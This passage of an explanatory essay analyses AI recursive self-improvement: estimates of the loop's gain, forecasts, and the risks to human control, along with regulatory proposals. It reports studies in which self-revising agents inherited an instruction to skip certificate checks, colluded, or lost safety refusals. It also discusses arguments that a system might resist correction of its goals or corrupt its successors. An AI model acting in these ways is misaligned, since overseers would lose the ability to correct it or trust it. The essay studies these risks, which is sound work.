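In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to measure the gain of the loop, which neither METR's estimate nor Anthropic's threshold measures. In their model, the gain is the product of the returns to research (r), how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

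Their estimate of r is about 1. They estimated how capability responds to efficiency from the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch index. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, which is a response of 6.5 in the units of their equation. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as extra compute does.

They had almost no evidence on how much research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how large the response would have to be for the product to pass 1. It would have to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

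To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster, so the estimate uses a starting speedup of 1, meaning no change. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had meanwhile reported a fourfold speedup with Mythos Preview. A rise from 1 to 4 over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The gain is therefore 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6.

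Several things could move these numbers.

The fourfold gain is in people's productivity, but the equation uses the productivity of research as a whole, including experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a fourfold gain in labour makes research only 2.1 times as productive, or about 5 per cent more productive for each of the 16 points, compounded. This estimate also combines data on two models, because staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

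An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the productivity gain per point. If productivity grew from 1 to 1.5 over the first eight points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last eight, the gain rose from about 5 per cent a point to 13 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. The October polls could be evidence of the same rise, but nobody outside Anthropic knows the score of the model that staff were rating. If it scored 24 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 12-fold gain would be about 11 per cent a point for labour and 6 per cent for research as a whole.

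The 15 per cent threshold may also be wrong, because it depends on r and on the assumption that better algorithms and more chips have the same effect on the index. Some algorithmic improvements only help very large models. If a given rise in algorithmic efficiency added a quarter fewer points than the same rise in computing power, the threshold would be about 20 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort from a laboratory's spending. On older data, one more index point is worth as much to a laboratory as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the same quality. The response is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. At 30 per cent, the share must pass about half before the loop reaches the threshold. At 15 per cent, even spending the whole research budget on AI researchers would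 not quite be enough. Laboratories don't publish this share. It has probably been small, but OpenAI's reported 100-fold rise in six months shows how quickly it can change.

On balance, the calibration suggests that the loop was below the threshold on average between early 2025 and mid-2026. It is too rough to rule out that the latest models have reached the threshold, or to confidently support Naam's much larger estimate of the shortfall.

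### Twice the pace with a gain of 0.5

METR's doubled pace and a gain below 1 can both be correct. Suppose that growing supplies of chips and staff would raise a laboratory's index score by 10 points a year without any help from AI, and that every point leads to half a point more through better research. The total is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20 points a year.

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace for as long as the outside supplies keep growing. By the same calculation, the calibrated gain of 0.6 would multiply the outside contribution by 2.5, which is within the range METR considered possible.

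If the supplies stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down with a gain of 0.5 but keep accelerating with a gain above 1. METR's finding about training compute rules out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It does not show which case applies, because training compute was still growing and the loop multiplies whatever that growth contributes.

A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the gain is only 0.5. The sum above takes several rounds to build up, so a laboratory that doubled its pace within a year could have a higher gain whose full effect hasn't appeared yet. Even a gain slightly above 1 would double the pace at some point before going further, and Burtsev found that crossing 1 need not cause a sudden jump.

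### Cotra's extrapolation and other forecasts

Cotra argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger effect on researchers. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half the progress and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

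Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is fixed, making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months keeping the same pace requires still more labour. Cotra estimates a labour speedup of about 10 times for Anthropic's researchers, with wide uncertainty, which is close to the 12 times in the staff polls.

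If this speedup compounds, faster researchers build better models, which speed up the researchers again. Cotra writes that extrapolating this naively leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra's arithmetic also gives a reason for doubt, because if doubling the pace takes a ninefold gain in labour, adding labour does little to speed up progress. On the same assumptions, with algorithms contributing half of progress, quadrupling the pace requires algorithmic progress seven times as fast and therefore 49 times the labour, even before ideas get harder to find. An explosion follows only if better models raise researchers' productivity faster than these requirements grow, and Cunningham and colleagues put that quantity below the threshold. The match with the polls adds little, because an emoji poll cannot distinguish a gain of 12 from a gain of 5.

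The estimate that doubling the pace of progress takes a 10-fold gain in labour is disputed. Under Kwa's rule, a 3.5-fold gain would be enough, while Anthropic once put the figure at about 40. The smaller the gain needed, the more easily further improvements in labour would speed up progress.

According to Cotra, superintelligence within a year would come much sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the speed-up that METR measured several months ahead of that scenario. Any forecast based on METR's estimate is subject to the same uncertainty about what is happening at one laboratory.

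Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research its models lead. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The forecast is about how independently Claude would work, and a laboratory with that much automation could still have a gain below 1.

Forecasters have recently been too cautious more often than too bold. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In an August 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8 per cent chance. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at about twice the old pace in 2026,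 which is already much of the way to a threefold increase. This is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, but it does not show that the acceleration will compound.

### A jump, a faster pace or a rising pace

On a sceptical reading, Anthropic made a single leap. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview on a forecasting blog, suggests that the model may belong to a new and larger class than its predecessors. If Anthropic used more training compute than its trend predicted, progress could slow once compute returned to trend. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the models' scores.

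According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same slope as before. Including the unreleased models makes this reading much harder to defend, because the estimated pace rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old one, and METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. METR is also confident that training compute did not grow faster, which weakens the explanation based on a larger model, at least for the period as a whole.

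Even lasting changes come in two kinds, which are hard to tell apart with a year of data. Suppose laboratories used to gain one index point a month. The table shows three that each gain 24 points in the first year, twice the old pace.

| What happened | First year | Next six months | Whole second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump of 12 points, then the old pace | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| The pace doubled and stayed there | 24 | 12 | 24 |
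| The pace rises by about 11 per cent a month | 24 | 29 | 84 |

Six more months would be enough to tell these examples apart, but real scores are noisier, developers release models at irregular intervals, and the benchmarks may run out of hard tasks when they matter most.

If Anthropic keeps up its doubled pace through 2027 without extra growth in other inputs, AI's contribution must be increasing, because ideas get harder to find and a single permanent boost to researchers raises the pace only for a while. For example, if r is 1 and staff and chips together triple research effort each year, efficiency normally triples each year too. To sustain double that pace, which is ninefold growth a year, effort must eventually grow ninefold a year as well, so AI must add a further threefold increase every year. An increasing contribution from AI would not prove that the gain exceeds 1, because the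 AI may be improving as a result of growing training compute.

### What laboratories could publish

More index scores would help distinguish a jump from a lasting change, especially if laboratories published the scores of unreleased models and the dates when most of their staff began using those models. But scores alone cannot distinguish a strong loop from a weak one fed by growing supplies. To do that, Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast each supply is growing and how much laboratories spend on it.

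They ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, because outsiders can't estimate recent growth in algorithmic efficiency without it. They also want research spending split between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, with a separate count of human researchers and engineers. Measuring efficiency at several model sizes would show whether new methods work only on the largest models. A record of which technical advances came from AI would be better evidence of its contribution than lines of code. METR saw some such data at Anthropic, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that the company redacted.

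The most useful number is the gain in research productivity from one more index point. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring it with a randomised trial of extra capability. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same chips and goals, and compare their progress after a few months. A one-point difference between the models would be too small to detect reliably, so they might be five points apart. If each point raised productivity by 9 per cent, the teams with the newer model would then be about 1.5 times as productive as the others, and if each point raised it by 15 per cent, about twice as productive. When METR tried to compare developers with and without AI, too many of them refused to work without it. This trial would avoid that problem because every team would have a model.

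## What happens to human control when the loop speeds up

Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last thing people needed to invent, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Ord and Chalmers both end the quotation before that condition.

Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it is hard to meet. People would learn the method of control from the machine, so they would have to trust its explanation before they had any means of controlling it. A machine that was not docile could describe a method that sounded right but did not work. By Good's definition, it would be better at writing that description than any person would be at checking it. His argument also needs a series of machines, each of which designs the next, so docility would have to last through the whole series.

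Good was writing about a machine far above human level. Most of the dangers people now associate with the loop could begin before a machine reaches that level, and few of them depend on the gain threshold.

### Which dangers need which threshold

Ord's first worry is that the loop would speed up what creates risks more than what reduces them. AI capabilities would advance faster than safety research, a company's own deliberations, and society's ability to understand and respond. Faster progress alone would be enough to cause this. For example, AI might be three years away from some dangerous ability, while a defence against it will take two years to build. If AI doubles the pace of capability research and does nothing for the defence, the ability arrives after 18 months, six months before the defence. If AI doubles the pace of both, the defence still comes first, but by six months instead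 of a year.

Whether attack and defence speed up equally depends on the field. Chan and colleagues think they could keep pace with each other in computer security, because both are largely digital. Biology is less balanced because, although AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally well, a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

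Ord also warns that each release would be a larger jump, which would remove any chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate strength. The acceleration measured so far would reduce that chance but not eliminate it. If a laboratory gains 10 index points a year and releases a model every three months, each release is a jump of 2.5 points. At twice the pace, the jump is 5 points. The laboratory could keep the jumps at 2.5 points by releasing twice as often, but people would then have six weeks with each model instead of three months. Either way, they would have half as long to learn from each level of ability. Only far faster progress would remove the chance almost entirely, and that would probably require a gain above 1 for several rounds.

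A flaw in one generation can also shape the next, almost regardless of how fast the loop runs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, in which one agent rewrites both a working agent and its own rewriting procedure. The benchmark included tasks with self-signed certificates, which websites issue to themselves without an outside authority vouching for them. The rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

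Inherited traits can be harder to spot than written instructions. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) cite research in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that did not visibly express it. They also warn that similar failures in several descendant models do not prove inheritance, since the same cause may have affected each one separately.

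A faster loop fits more generations into a year. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of picking up a lasting flaw that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations is about 40 per cent. Ten generations take five years at two a year, but only ten months at one a month.

Ord also considers deliberate corruption, in which a single AI with aims of its own tampers with every later system. The certificate experiment is not evidence of this, since nothing in it required a hidden aim. Deliberate corruption would require a model to have such an aim, know how to pass it on, and have enough influence over its successor's training. Full independence would make this easier, but a model that writes most of the training code might have the opportunity even while people still choose the research directions.

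Chan and colleagues argue that as staff do less of the research, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find faults. They estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty of about ten times in either direction. This is based on OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day and a study in which models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. If 5,000 people supervised these AI researchers, each person would have about seven seconds to check one AI researcher's day of work. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, and that the company uses all this capacity for research. The danger grows as a laboratory approaches the independence threshold, whatever the gain, so a fully automated loop with a gain of 0.5 would be just as hard to supervise as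 one with a higher gain.

Finally, the leader's advantage could widen. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a laboratory six months ahead has methods 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency grows ninefold a year for both, the same six-month lead makes its methods three times as efficient. Faster progress alone can widen the gap this way, but for the leader to pull away permanently, either its own loop must have a gain above 1 or its rivals must be unable to copy what it finds. Chan and colleagues fear that even the prospect of a decisive lead could tempt a rival state to strike first, which requires only that the rival believe in the threshold. They add that the spread of AI technology to other developers could help preserve the balance.

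### Would a system keep its aims?

Several of these dangers depend on what happens to a system's goals as it changes. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system would protect its goals, because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it has now, and a future version with different goals would usually do less to achieve them. Suppose a program's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. One rewrite would double its speed, and another would triple its speed but change its goal to finding only short proofs. If most of the theorems need long proofs, the program will choose the first rewrite. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also uses its current utility function to judge changes to that function.

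The argument that a self-improving system would protect its goals is reassuring only if those goals are right to begin with. Such a system would keep good goals through many rewrites, but if its goals were bad, it would have a reason to resist people who tried to correct them. It might be able to explain how to control it and still not cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that an idealised agent keeps its goals if it judges the future by its present goals and foresees the effects of modifying itself. But in 2020 Tětek and colleagues found that self-modification could gradually undo the good aims of an agent with limited reasoning. Even a flawless reasoner has trouble proving that it can trust its successor, a problem known as the Löb obstacle.

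Omohundro's argument also assumes that the system decides which changes to accept and can tell how each would affect its goals. In present loops, a change is usually kept because it raised a score. Nothing in such a loop compares the new version's aims with the old one's, so the opposite worry, that aims will drift, fits current systems better. A system's aims might also drift while it is too weak to notice, and it might later become capable enough to protect whatever aims it has ended up with.

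### Experiments on drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that worked on real bug reports for three rounds and summarised the strategies that helped. Its weights stayed the same. The researchers then asked the agent for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its prompt. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests without them and 54.4 per cent with them. Successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so about a quarter of requests made with the strategies met neither a refusal nor a working result. Because the agent had no memory at all in the condition without strategies, the comparison does not show whether the strategies themselves weakened its refusals or whether any long text about coding would have done the same.

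Drift also appeared when the weights changed. Shao and colleagues trained two small models with the Absolute Zero method for 200 steps and measured safety every 10 steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually through the run.

Newly trained behaviour may be especially fragile. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a coding tool on mathematical problems. They used two standard methods: DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, which learns from rewards. They then gave the models a growing record of easy problems, on which the tool was not worth its cost, and tested them on hard ones. The tool cost 0.5 units more than unaided reasoning, and a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so the tool was worth using whenever it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

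| Model | Tool use, start | Tool use, round 5 | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both trained versions started ahead of the original model on hard problems and finished behind it. The decline looks more like ordinary decay than the tipping point Han and colleagues describe. In the GRPO version, tool use fell by 15.9, 8.9, 5.7, 4.5 and 5.1 points in successive rounds, so the drift mostly slowed instead of reinforcing itself. Using a calculator-like tool is also only a stand-in for safe behaviour. The drift came from the record in the prompt, so deleting the record would presumably reverse it.

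Their other experiment does contain a threshold. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough of them did and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion with GRPO cut the initial rate from 76.8 to 35.7 per cent. Over the next rounds, collusion rose again where two or four colluders sufficed, because the agents saw it succeed. Where it took six or eight, early failures discouraged it. This resembles Turing's pile, except that collusion spreads instead of ideas.

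Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to trace failures to particular updates in their paper *SEABench*. They built a simulated personal assistant with 89 files about a fictional user, and wrote 48 sequences of tasks. In the first part of each sequence, the agent could revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. They then prevented further revisions and gave the agent tasks in which a habit it had learned might do harm. For example, an agent that had learned to give complete answers might pass on access details that the recipient did not need. A matching agent that never revised itself attempted the same tasks.

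Das and colleagues compared the pairs for three language models and for each part the agent could revise. The self-revising agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. In every comparison, they also had safety failures that were traced to earlier revisions, while their partners stayed safe. This safety difference is weak evidence about everyday use, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the revised agent would fail and its unrevised partner would pass. The experiment does show that ordinary requests, with no attacker involved, can produce a useful habit that later causes harm.

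Drift can also go the other way. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a web-browsing agent shifted towards the behaviour recorded in its memory. Memories of completed tasks made unsafe actions more common, while memories of refusals made them rarer but also led the agent to turn down more legitimate requests.

None of these systems needed a gain above 1 or had to work without people. But most of the experiments lasted only a few rounds, and the improvement procedure generally stayed fixed. Pu and colleagues say that evidence remains limited for systems that revise their own improvement procedure and then reuse it, the case that matters most for the seed AI argument.

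If the evaluator changes along with the agent, the standard can drift. Pu and colleagues review a study in which researchers removed the fixed reference points from a system whose skills and tests evolved together. One test of report writing then passed almost everything. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes controlling drift more generally by measuring it in every cycle, comparing it with limits set in a calibration phase, and building safety constraints into what the system optimises. The limits may need revising as the system becomes less like the versions used to set them.

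### Time, chips and automated safety work

The counterargument is that as long as a new model takes months to train, a laboratory can test each one before using it to build the next. This does protect against passing on flaws in a model's weights, but it doesn't cover scaffolds and memories, which can change within hours. Most of the drift experiments studied scaffolds and memories.

Companies still decide how much computing power their agents may use, which gives them another way to slow the loop. Anthropic expects that if AI systems came to build their successors unaided, the pace would depend entirely on the supply of computing power and how efficiently the systems used it. Whoever controlled the chips could then slow the loop directly. But as software improves, the same number of chips can do more AI research. If efficiency triples every year, keeping the amount of research constant would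 mean cutting the number of chips by two-thirds each year. Whoever controls the chips must also be willing to limit their use while competitors do not.

AI can speed up safety research too, as Anthropic's agents did on the problem of supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, where results could be scored. It is harder to score whether a new model has a hidden aim, although researchers could plant known faults in test models and count how many an automated investigator finds. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem. Anthropic is least certain about this part of the future. Its models might discover better ways to align their successors, or the rare faults in present models might compound from one generation to the next.

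Progress may also be uneven. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could far surpass people in mathematics or computer security long before it does so in general, which would leave more time to respond. Even generally superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and regulators.

These points count most against a sudden catastrophe caused by one program rewriting itself overnight. They count less against the danger that capabilities could grow faster than defences, because that can happen over years.

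### The proposals of 2026

Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that several AI executives joined a call in mid-September 2026 to slow the technology down. It also quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, who called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Chan and colleagues published a more detailed warning on 28 September. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports them as saying that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, but adds later that they consider it far from certain. In the paper, they write "could". They judge that AI's productivity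 gains have not yet reached the level an explosion requires, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

The authors first want governments to be able to see how AI companies use AI in their own research. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else has access, and current reporting laws either cover this use poorly or do not specify what to report. Governments could require companies to disclose how much of their research AI does and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. They could also place auditors inside the companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants.

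To slow the loop, Ord suggests monthly speed limits on capability, enforced pauses at set levels, and bans on some approaches. In their warning, Chan and colleagues also propose a speed limit, along with the means to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers by holding back every company except a favourite.

A speed limit can be set without knowing the loop's gain, but it needs a measure of progress. If the measure is algorithmic efficiency, the usual tripling each year is about 10 per cent a month, and a limit of 20 per cent a month would still allow ninefold growth in a year. The limit would also have to cover unreleased models, because they do the research.

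A pause at a set level has to allow for overshoot. If a danger begins at 170 on some index and each model scores 5 points higher than the last, the pause must come by 165. If the jumps grow to 12 points, it must come by 158.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. One company could pause immediately, but that would mainly change who was in the lead. An agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would be hard to check because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

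### Rules for a threshold that is hard to see

A law that applied once the gain passed 1 would be almost impossible to enforce today, because estimates of the gain fall on both sides of 1 and crossing it need not cause a visible jump. Chan and colleagues concede that even defining an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see today's use of AI in research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare that use to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

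The pace of progress is easier to measure, and Anthropic's policy uses a doubling of it as a threshold. The measurement is still rough, though. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the old pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If errors of that relative size are typical, a rule that applied at a measured doubling would miss about half the laboratories whose true pace had just doubled. Lowering the trigger to 1.6 times would catch nearly all of them, but would occasionally stop a laboratory that had sped up by only 10 per cent. Which error is worse depends on how much harm a needless pause would do compared with a missed explosion, and a better estimate of the speedup would not settle that.

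A rule can also depend on an event instead of an estimate. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper on automated AI research, cites a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024. It would prohibit AI from improving itself or other AI unless people explicitly approved the change and helped to make it. A company can tell whether a person approved a training run without measuring how much the run improved the AI. But the paper says the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear, and someone with seven seconds to examine a day's work could approve every change and still comply with the red line's wording.
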